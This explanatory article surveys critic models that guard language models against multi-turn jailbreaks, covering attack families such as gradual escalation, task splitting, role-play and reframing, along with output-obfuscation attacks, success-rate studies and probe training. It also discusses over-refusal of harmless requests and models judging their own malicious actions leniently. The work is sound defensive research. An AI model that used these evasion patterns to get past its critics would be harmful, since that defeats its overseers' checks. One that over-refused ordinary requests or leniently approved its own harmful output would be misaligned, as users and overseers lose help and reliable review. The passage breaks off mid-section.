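# Critic models as a defence against multi-turn jailbreak attacks on large language models

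## What is a critic model, and what is it meant to stop?

A critic model scores a large language model's replies, or the state of the conversation, so that software can block or replace harmful output before the user receives it. The critic can be a separate model or a small trained component. The language model it protects is called the target model. Critics are a common defence against jailbreaks, which are attempts to obtain output that the target model's developer has forbidden, such as help with building a weapon.

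The target model has some protection of its own. After it learns to predict text, its developer gives it safety training, which rewards it for refusing harmful requests. The model learns these refusals from examples, with no fixed rule to enforce them, and attackers look for wordings and situations that the examples did not cover. More safety training also has a drawback. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) point out in *Robust Critics* that safety-trained models often refuse harmless questions that merely resemble attacks, and that further training tends to worsen the conflict between blocking attacks and answering harmless questions.

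Many jailbreaks consist of a single message, but a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several turns, each consisting of a user message and the reply to it. As a harmless example, suppose a tutoring service forbids its assistant to write graded coursework. A user asks what makes a good history essay, then asks for an outline on the causes of the French Revolution, then for a sample opening paragraph, then for the next paragraph in the same style. After a few more turns the user has a complete essay. A pupil with a deadline could have sent these messages, but so could a teacher who wants a model answer for the class. If the user now asks for a few spelling mistakes, the request is odd but innocent by itself, but together with the earlier messages it suggests fairly strongly that a pupil plans to hand in the essay as their own.

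In a multi-turn jailbreak, the intent "resides in no single message" (*SpecGuard*, 2026). Belaire and colleagues likewise conclude that a defender can't tell an attacker from a curious user by one turn alone, because a sincere user may ask an alarming question and an attack may begin with a bland one.

### What critics read and what they do

Critics differ in how much of the conversation they read. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) put one classifier on the input and another on the output, and the output classifier judged the reply without the input. This catches obviously harmful replies but does little for the tutoring service, because a good paragraph on bread prices in 1789 looks the same whoever asked for it. Attackers can also exploit this gap. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that testers could get the target model to write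 replies whose harmful meaning sometimes couldn't be understood without the question. They therefore moved to an exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the conversation that led to it, while the target model is still writing.

Other critics follow the whole conversation. The critic in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) keeps a short record, from turn to turn, of how far the topic has drifted and how much the user has already disclosed.

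A critic can use the target model's activations instead of text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies the activations *h* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability: *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Because the target model has already computed *h*, the probe adds almost no computation. It does require access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model over the internet normally lacks.

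A system can use the critic's score in several ways. Most systems block the reply if the score is too high and send the user a stock refusal instead. In a cascade, a critic that takes little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. A critic that follows the whole conversation can also raise an alarm when the evidence from several turns adds up. Or the target model can write several candidate replies and the system can use the critic's scores to choose one, as in Belaire and colleagues' Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling. For the tutoring service, choosing has an advantage over blocking, because one candidate may explain how to plan the next paragraph without writing it. That reply would be quite helpful to the pupil and acceptable to the teacher.

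### Llama Guard

Critics that classify text are older than chatbots, and websites have long used them to moderate comments. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that these tools were poorly suited to conversations with an AI because they enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish the risk in what a user asks from the risk in what a model supplies. The team, at Meta, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general language model, into a guard model, which is a critic that classifies text as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

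Llama Guard takes four inputs: the policy as a numbered list of categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required answer format. It then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. The probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score. To train the model to apply the policy it was given rather than a memorised one, its developers sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the label to "safe".

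Llama Guard did far better than the moderation tools of the time on its own test set. It scored 0.945 on user messages and 0.953 on replies, against 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation tool. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that are flagged. The test set followed Llama Guard's own policy, which gave it an advantage. On ToxicChat, an outside collection of real user messages, its lead over OpenAI's tool was small, 0.626 to 0.588.

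For multi-turn attacks, Llama Guard's training data matters more than these scores. The model accepts long conversations, but the team fine-tuned it on 13,997 labelled single exchanges, built from only the first user message of each conversation in an older dataset. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of jailbreak defences, later tested Llama Guard against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns and adjusts to the replies. The attacker succeeded on 91% of its goals against a small Llama 3 model with no critic, and on 96% with Llama Guard checking the replies. The test had only 100 goals, so the rise is probably noise, but there is no sign that Llama Guard protected the model. Most of the other critics in the comparison did no better.

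Llama Guard has since had several successors and many competitors. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including Llama Guard 4. The best specialised critics and the best general-purpose models prompted to act as judges both detected 93 to 96% of plainly harmful text. On disguised requests, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate in three of four datasets. The study's own jailbreak set disguises single requests, so these results are only weak evidence of how well either type detects attacks that build up over a conversation.

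### Separate critics and models that check themselves

Since a general-purpose model judges harm so well, the target model could check its own work instead of relying on a second model. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), the model stops at intervals while writing to judge whether its text so far is harmful. In *TRACE* (2026), it writes an assessment of the conversation, including a risk score from 1 to 5, before it writes the reply. The worry with self-checking is that the context that led the model to comply will also lead it to approve.

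*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rate actions, such as a change to a program. A model rated an action either in a fresh context or as a follow-up in the conversation where it had just produced the action. Ratings of the same action were more lenient in the follow-up. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted malicious instruction. Telling the model that it was the author had little effect. The leniency came from the action's position in the model's own earlier turn, and it was strongest when the model really had written the action. These experiments concern code and the use of software tools, not chat jailbreaks. If the result carries over, a fresh context provides much of the benefit that people expect from a separate critic, even when the same model fills both roles.

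*Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Gallego, 2024) compares the two arrangements and adds a hybrid. In the basic procedure, the target model replies, writes a critique of what is harmful in its reply, then rewrites the reply using the critique. In the variant with a separate critic, the critique comes from Prometheus, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to evaluate text, so two models have to be run. The hybrid averages their weights, θ<sub>merged</sub> = ½θ<sub>target</sub> + ½θ<sub>critic</sub>, and the merged model carries out all three steps. The averaging is possible because the Prometheus models are fine-tuned versions of the two target models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

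Gallego created the attacks by placing jailbreak texts from internet forums in front of harmful instructions, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful output.

| Defence | ASR, Mistral-7B | ASR, Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| Target model critiques and rewrites | 79% | 10% |
| Separate critic writes the critique | 54% | 4% |
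| Merged model, no critique | 88% | 79% |
| Merged model critiques and rewrites | 21% | 0% |

Merging alone barely reduced the attack success rate (ASR), and Mixtral's ASR rose. Merging helped only when the merged model also critiqued its reply and revised it. A separate critic worked better than plain self-critique on both models, most clearly on the smaller one, whose own critiques were evidently poor. Gallego also fine-tuned the 7B models on the revised replies so that they could skip the critique in use. ASR then fell to 2% with or without merging. On unfamiliar jailbreak texts, it fell to 2% for the merged model and 6% for the unmerged one.

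The study is indirect evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks, because every attack was a single message and none adapted to the defence. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, decided which replies were harmful, so the figures include its mistakes. Gallego checked that merging did not lower scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests, but did not check whether the defended models refused harmless requests.

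### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A defence can reach an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by refusing everything, so a low ASR means little without a measure of how the defence affects harmless users. Belaire and colleagues report two rates. The defence success rate (DSR) is the share of adversarial conversations in which the defended model gives no harmful help. The goal completion rate (GCR) is the share of benign conversations in which the user gets a correct and safe answer. GCR falls when the model answers badly or over-refuses, meaning that it refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. A common example is refusing to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process.

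Within one study, DSR may equal 100% minus ASR, but it is not safe to convert one to the other across studies, because each study chooses its own definition of an attempt and its own judge. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. A study that also counted a 4 would report a higher ASR from the same replies.

A low attack success rate (ASR) also does not show that the critic stopped the attacks. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the critic lets the text through and the target model produces the harmful content. In their tests, Llama Guard passed 95% of a set of jailbreak prompts in Bengali when it screened only user messages. The ASR was 4.4%, the same as with no critic, because the target model rarely gave a harmful answer to those prompts.

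A critic that blocks also needs a decision threshold, the score at or above which the system intervenes. In an invented example of ten conversations, the critic scores five attacks at 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.25, and five harmless conversations at 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The example assumes that the target model gives correct help in every conversation the critic lets through.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless users stopped | ASR | DSR | GCR |
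|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0% | 100% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 stops no harmless conversations in this example. Catching any more attacks means stopping some, and catching the last one, the patient attacker at 0.25, means stopping three of the five. No threshold can separate the two groups, because the harmless conversation at 0.70 scores higher than three of the attacks. Only a critic that ranks conversations better would help. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. This is true of 20 of the 25 possible pairs in the example, so the AUROC is 0.80.

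Attacks make up far less than half of real traffic, so developers set thresholds according to the harm to ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues chose theirs so that an early version of their exchange classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Even at that rate, the classifier would refuse a thousand of every million conversations.

A threshold set in this way can become inaccurate when the target model is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set linear probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the target model with an updated version without changing the probes or thresholds. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these comparisons.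 An update that raises all scores together pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, so a developer who monitors only the AUROC will not notice. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, they brought the rate back to its target by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold.

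## Which multi-turn attack patterns does a critic have to recognise?

A critic can tell attackers from harmless users only if their conversations differ in something the critic reads. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, groups multi-turn attacks into five families: gradual escalation, splitting a task into parts, persona and role-play, reframing a request after a refusal, and contextual ambiguity. The boundaries between these families are loose, and an attacker can combine them. But the evidence appears in a different place in each family, so a critic that reliably catches one can miss another. Conley and Chang tested models without critics, so we can only infer which critic suits which family from what each critic reads.

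### What each family looks like to a critic

In gradual escalation, the conversation starts on a broad, harmless subject and moves in small steps towards something forbidden. Each message resembles the one before it, so a critic that compares neighbouring messages detects little change, even though the first and latest messages differ a lot. A critic is more likely to detect the attack if it tracks how far the topic has drifted over the whole conversation. Drift is weak evidence by itself, because students also move from general questions to detailed ones. *TRACE* therefore applies its escalation label only when the move from broad to specific is also harmful. An exchange classifier can catch the same attack at its last step, when the reply contains forbidden material, but the target model may already have supplied much useful background.

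When an attacker splits a harmful task across several turns, each message and reply can be harmless on its own, so the critic needs to see the earlier turns and work out what the parts add up to. *TRACE* applies this label only when the user is deliberately assembling the parts into a harmful whole. This excludes people who simply ask about several related things, but it means the critic has to guess at a purpose the user never states.

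In a role-play attack, the user gives the target model a character or a fictional setting, and the later replies stay within it. Role-play is easy to notice, but many harmless users also use it for fun or to write fiction, so a critic that treated every persona as a warning sign would stop many of them. The reply is better evidence, because working instructions are just as usable when a fictional character recites them. Even a classifier that reads only the reply has a fair chance of catching this attack, provided its training included harmful material in fictional form.

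Reframing has an unusually clear sign, which is that the target model has already refused once. The user then pursues the same aim in a different form, and may use the earlier refusal or a partial concession as leverage. A critic needs to read the refusal and the new message together, because the new message alone looks like a fresh and perhaps mild request. However, over-refusal produces the same sequence. A programmer whose question about killing a frozen process is refused will also rephrase it and try again. The critic therefore can't rely on counting refusals and has to judge whether the underlying aim was harmful.

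In a contextual ambiguity attack, the request has both an innocent and a harmful reading, and the surrounding conversation supports the innocent one. A critic may find only a mismatch, such as more detail than the stated purpose requires. A critic that scores interpretations of the user's intent seems best suited to these attacks, because it can weigh both readings. An exchange classifier can instead estimate whether the reply would help someone who meant the harmful one. The risk of false alarms is high with these attacks. *TRACE* excludes research and teaching framings from its list of suspicious cues as long as they fit a normal, benign request.

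*SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks with its own list of attack types, also found that the types exploit largely separate weaknesses. A model that resists one type may be vulnerable to another, and the study concludes that no single defence can cover them all.

### How often the attacks succeed

Some defences that looked strong in 2024 did badly when people attacked them in conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the data company Scale, human testers tried to get models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Their attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 70% against defences with reported single-digit ASRs under automated single-turn attacks. The study collected 537 jailbreaks with 2,912 messages, or about five messages each. Because the comparison replaced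 both programs with people and single messages with conversations, it can't show which change mattered more.

In 2026, Conley and Chang tested single messages and conversations side by side. They used 15 closed models, meaning models whose weights are not public, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The models received 30,090 single-turn prompts (2,006 each) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Eight of the models show the range of results:

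| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Models with a low single-turn ASR did not always have a low multi-turn ASR. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe against single messages, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, so that it worked through a problem before replying, its multi-turn ASR halved.

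All three Amazon Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message attacks. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, although a third of the single messages succeeded against it. The study does not establish why, but the two sets of prompts may rely on different tricks. Single-turn failures clustered in a few kinds of prompt, and if the multi-turn attacks don't use those kinds, a model weak against them would do badly only on the single messages.

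Attack success rate (ASR) varied less across the five attack families than across models. Pooled over all models, ASR ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. A developer choosing which attacks to train a critic on will therefore learn more from the target model's failures than from each family's average ASR.

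These percentages do not estimate risk in ordinary use, because Cisco's team chose prompts partly for their high success rates and tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add. The table's two columns also measure different things. A single-turn attempt is one prompt, but the study counted each attack in a conversation separately, and conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack may therefore be higher than the multi-turn ASR.

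Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. In a post about the study, it concluded that protection has to move outside the model, into guardrails and monitoring, and mentioned that the findings help inform its product AI Defense. The figures support the claim that these models need further protection, but the study tested no guardrails, so it provides no evidence that they work. Chang said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it.

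### When does the danger become visible?

A critic that adds up evidence over a conversation is useful only if some evidence appears before the harmful reply. Two studies seem to disagree about whether it does. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an automated attacker trained for multi-turn persuasion obtained a harmful reply in the first turn for 63 to 71% of the test requests, depending on the target model. In *THRD*, which presents a defence that combines risk signals from several turns, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that over 70% of attacks got past the first turn before the defence caught them.

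| First refusal by the THRD defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 18.0% | 29.1% |
| Turn 2 | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| Turn 3 or later | 26.2% | 9.1% |

Feng and colleagues recorded the turn in which a target model with no critic first produced harmful text, whereas Ma and colleagues recorded the turn in which their defence first refused, which may come before or after any harm. The design of the defence also shifts first refusals towards turn 2, because it checks a reply only after the user has received it and uses the result to make its decision at the next turn. If the first message looked innocent but the reply was harmful, the defence could not refuse before turn 2.

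The attackers differed as well. Feng and colleagues gave their attacker a larger reward for earlier success, and successes came later when they removed that incentive, so the attacker's speed is partly a result of its training. Ma and colleagues used X-Teaming, the automated attacker that plans over several turns, and attribute the peak at turn 2 to opening messages designed to look benign. Both studies used small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four in one study and two in the other, so neither result can safely be applied to the large commercial models in Cisco's study.

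*SafeDialBench* found a third pattern, in which safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply. The study attributes the drop to a gradual build-up of context. The benchmark scores the safety of the target model's replies, so its measure is closer to Feng and colleagues' than to Ma and colleagues', yet the drop comes much later than in Feng and colleagues' results. The most likely reason is that the attacks differ, since an attacker that learns to succeed quickly will cause a drop earlier than a dialogue that leads up to its subject slowly, even on the same model.

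Multi-turn jailbreaks probably don't become dangerous at any typical turn, so a defender can't count on a warning period. A fast attack gives the critic no conversation history, so it has to judge the first reply on its own merits, while in a slow attack the history may hold most of the evidence. Ma and colleagues' defence caught nearly all the attacks within three turns, which they take as a sign that current attacks escalate fairly predictably. They expect more trouble from attacks that spread their intent over much longer conversations.

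### Conversation or repeated attempts?

A multi-turn attacker has two advantages over someone who sends a single message. The conversation can change how the target model understands a request, and the attacker gets more attempts. The extra attempts alone can greatly increase the chance of success. If a single message succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. A conversational attack that needed ten messages to reach an ASR of 40% would therefore do no better than ten separate single-message attempts.

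The kind of critic a defender needs depends on why multi-turn attacks succeed. If they succeed mainly because the attacker can keep trying, a critic that better judges single exchanges would help a great deal, as would a limit on the number of attempts. But a critic that sees only one message at a time will keep failing, however good it becomes, if the attacks depend on how the conversation develops.

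Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much five published multi-turn attacks depend on the number of attempts. They ran each attack on 159 HarmBench requests, first with the settings its inventors had used and up to 50 messages to the target model, then with at most ten messages, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which an attack counts as successful only if three different judges agree. The results for GPT-5 were:

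| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming lost much of their success when attempts were limited, with ASRs falling by 12 to 36 percentage points across all four target models in this test. The ASR of Crescendo, a gradual-escalation attack, barely changed. Cisco also uses the name Crescendo for the whole family of gradual-escalation attacks. Foot-in-the-Door remained effective with fewer attempts, but its ASR dropped sharply under the stricter judging rule, so most of its apparent success came from a lenient judge. Chain of Attack fell from first place under the original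 conditions to third under the strictest ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with each other, so their figures do not show how much of the advantage over single messages would remain. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, and report that categories of attack that appear benign in single-turn tests can be much more effective over several turns. This does not isolate the effect of conversation either, because they generated many message sequences, tried them on several models and kept the ones that worked often enough. Even when one of these attacks succeeds at the first attempt, many earlier attempts went into selecting it.

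A cleaner test keeps the content the same and changes only the number of turns. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) did this with harmful aims that the researchers had broken into smaller questions. GPT-4 scored the replies as significantly less harmful when all the questions were in one message than when they were asked over several turns. In *M2S*, however, human jailbreaks from Li and colleagues' collection often worked as well or better when condensed into single messages, with gains of up to 17.5 percentage points.

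These two results are compatible if attackers use conversation partly to find out what works. The people who wrote the jailbreaks in Li and colleagues' collection could adjust to the model's replies, and a condensed version keeps what they learned without repeating the process. The questions in *Speak Out of Turn* came from breaking up an aim in advance, so there was less learning to carry over into a single message. On this reading, the conversation itself helps attackers, but the published multi-turn ASRs overstate by how much. The evidence does not yet allow a reliable estimate of how much of the attacks' success comes from the conversation itself and how much from what attackers learn during it.

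Repeated attempts within one conversation also give a critic evidence, because each refusal and each new version of the request remains in the transcript. If the attacker starts a new conversation, the critic has no record of the earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues' limited setting ruled out such fresh starts, which may explain part of the drop in ASR. A provider could approximate that limit by counting flagged attempts across all of a user's conversations, but a critic that reads one conversation at a time cannot do this.

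## How is a critic trained to judge a reply within its conversation?

To judge a reply within its conversation, a critic must take both as input. Anthropic's older Constitutional Classifiers used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past both.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a longer text. No single part looks harmful to the input classifier, and the target model puts the pieces together only when it begins to answer. In an output obfuscation attack, the target model disguises its reply, sometimes in a way that a reader can understand only with the user's message.

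Both kinds of attack make the target model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers but receive a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the large gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could degrade answers less.

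A multi-turn jailbreak can cause the same problem without any disguise. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) likewise concludes from the published attacks that a detector has to reason over the dialogue history.

### Anthropic's exchange classifier

The exchange classifier first scores the user's prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, while the target model writes, it scores the reply in batches of tokens, each together with everything before it. If any score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the rest of the reply. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every batch, the system stores the computation for earlier text and processes only the new tokens.

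Judging a reply within its conversation helps against both scattered requests and disguised replies. When the target model assembles a scattered request, the result often looks like the ciphers that input classifiers already learn to block. A disguised reply is easier to recognise when the critic can see the message that set up the disguise.

The training data are synthetic. Anthropic writes a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what content is allowed or forbidden, in this case concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate example conversations from these rules, and each example takes its label from the rule behind it. No human has to read and label dangerous text, and a developer who changes the policy can generate new data. However, the generated conversations may not resemble real ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that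 data closer to real traffic, and examples near the border between allowed and forbidden content, could improve the classifiers.

Anthropic made the first exchange classifier by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 3.5, a small general-purpose model, on data of this kind. The classifier had no training specific to exchanges. The team used its ordinary input classifier after finding that it also worked well on a prompt and reply together. In tests by human attackers, the new system had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the old pair of classifiers.

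The exchange classifier read more text than the old output classifier, but it was also a stronger model, since the old one was smaller than Haiku. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from context. The result is also only indirect evidence about gradual escalation, because the human attackers were looking for one strategy that would work on eight weapons questions and had no particular reason to build up a conversation slowly.

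### When one label covers the whole exchange

Any critic that works while the reply is still being written is harder to train because the training exchanges are labelled only as a whole, as containing harmful content or not. The critic must decide at every point in the reply, often before anything harmful has appeared.

Suppose two pupils ask the tutoring assistant about bread prices in 1789, and both replies open with the same three sentences of background. The first reply then writes a paragraph of the pupil's essay, which the service forbids, while the second explains how to plan the paragraph. In the training data, the whole first exchange is labelled harmful and the whole second exchange harmless, but a critic that has read only as far as the third sentence should judge both replies harmless so far.

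Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this problem when they trained a linear probe on the target model's activations. At each token *t*, the probe computes a raw score, or logit, and turns it into a probability:

*z*<sub>t</sub> = *w*·*h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*, *p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*z*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is a single list of the activations from all the target model's layers. A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, 3 means about 0.95, and −3 means about 0.05.

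The team changed the usual training method in two ways. They averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*<sub>t</sub> = (*z*<sub>t</sub> + *z*<sub>t−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16

The averaging keeps one odd token from stopping a harmless reply. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which is on the harmless side. If all sixteen score 1, the average is 1, so steady, moderate evidence counts for more than a single spike. In use, the probe replaces this window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

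The other change was to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* when the label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "harmless". A standard method would average this over all positions in the reply. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position a weight:

loss = Σ<sub>t</sub> *a*<sub>t</sub> × cross-entropy(label, σ(*z̄*<sub>t</sub>)), where *a*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*z̄*<sub>s</sub>/τ)

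A softmax turns the probe's scores into weights that add up to 1, giving the most weight to the positions scored as most harmful. The setting τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and the team used τ = 1.

Two invented probes show what the weights do in the tutoring example. Each probe scores four points in each reply, three in the shared opening and one in the part where the replies differ. The accurate probe gives the opening a logit of −3, the forbidden paragraph 3 and the planning advice −3. The hedging probe gives the same scores at the last point but 0 throughout the opening, which favours neither label.

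| Loss | Accurate probe | Hedging probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, harmful exchange | 2.30 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary average, harmless exchange | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary average, mean of both | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| Softmax-weighted, harmful exchange | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Softmax-weighted, harmless exchange | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Softmax-weighted, mean of both | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The accurate probe has the higher loss under the ordinary average. In the harmful exchange, its loss is about 3.05 at each of the three opening points, because it scores them as harmless but they are labelled harmful. Training would push its score towards 0.5 for every such opening. Softmax weighting gives those three points together less than 1% of the weight in the harmful exchange, and the accurate probe then has the lower loss in both exchanges.

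A probe can't get a low loss by scoring everything as harmless. If it scored all four points of the harmful exchange at −3, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 3.05. The softmax weights also penalise false alarms heavily. One confident mistake, a logit of 3 at a single point in the harmless exchange and −3 elsewhere, gives a loss of 3.03, compared with only 0.80 under the ordinary average. The heavier penalty suits the system because one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless reply.

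### What the probe adds to a fine-tuned classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices by training probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and running them on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain weapons information. None of these testers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The team set every critic to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so that none could score better by refusing more.

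The best probe had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1.4%. Averaging and softmax weights each lowered the ASR, and using both lowered it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones, and using every layer worked better than using every second or fourth. The team used about a quarter of the full training set and found that more data did not help.

Anthropic's earlier work handled the labelling problem differently, judging an exchange by the highest score the critic had given so far. This seems to suit a system that stops at the first alarm, but it can make training difficult because only the highest-scoring position contributes to learning. A compromise starts with ordinary scores and moves gradually towards the highest score. Probes trained by either method let more attacks through than the probe with averaging and softmax weights.

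The probe beat the smaller of two fine-tuned exchange classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, even though the team had set all the critics to the same refusal rate on WildChat. A critic's false alarm rate for the general public can evidently understate its rate for chemistry students.

Combining a probe with a fine-tuned classifier worked even better. The combined score is a weighted average of the two logits, α*z*<sub>probe</sub> + (1 − α)*z*<sub>classifier</sub>. If the classifier gives an attack a logit of −1 and the probe gives it 3, equal weights produce a score of 1, so a system with a threshold of 0 would catch an attack that the classifier alone would miss. Combining the probe with the larger classifier let fewer attacks through than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers.

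The likely reason is that the probe and the larger classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how pairs of critics ranked the same jailbreak attempts, and found that the probe and the larger classifier agreed less than the two fine-tuned classifiers did. All the critics were trained on the same kind of data. But the probe uses the target model's representation of the conversation, while a separate classifier builds its own from the text, so wording that misleads the classifier may not mislead the probe.

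These results have two weaknesses. The team chose α on the same exchanges they tested on, which inflates the combination's results, though equal weights did almost as well. They also counted an attack as stopped if the critic raised an alarm at any point in the reply, even if much of the harmful text had already reached the user. They acknowledge that this may make the ASR look lower than it is.

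### Three other ways to train a critic

Few developers have Anthropic's data or access to a large model's activations, and other teams have trained critics in quite different ways. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (STREAM; Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses training dialogues in which people labelled every turn and a language model wrote the reasoning behind the labels. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) cuts conversations down to the user's messages before training. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) relies on a very large number of conversations with one label each.

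| | STREAM | Defensive M2S | Hierarchical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2,177 dialogues built from known attacks | 779 long conversations, half of them unsafe | 98,626 conversations, half of them jailbreaks |
| Labels | Intent, category and severity for each turn, with generated reasoning | One per conversation | One per conversation |
| What the critic reads | The dialogue so far | The user's messages only | The history up to the latest user message |
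| Main result | ASR against GPT-4.1 fell from 83.3% to 40.7% | Caught 93.8% of attacks in the best of nine set-ups | Caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations |

The last row is no ranking, because the teams measured different things on different conversations.

For STREAM, human raters marked whether each prompt or reply showed an intent to attack. If it did, they chose from 37 categories of harm and gave each a severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote an explanation that led to the human label. Kuo and colleagues used the results to fine-tune a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to produce the explanation and a warning, one token at a time. When this critic detects a risk, it adds its warning to the user's message without blocking anything, and the target model determines the response.

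The training clearly mattered. The same small model without it barely helped GPT-4.1, with an average ASR of 79.3% over three attack methods, and the best of the other critics reached 66.0%. But the average of 40.7% for STREAM hides a large difference between attacks:

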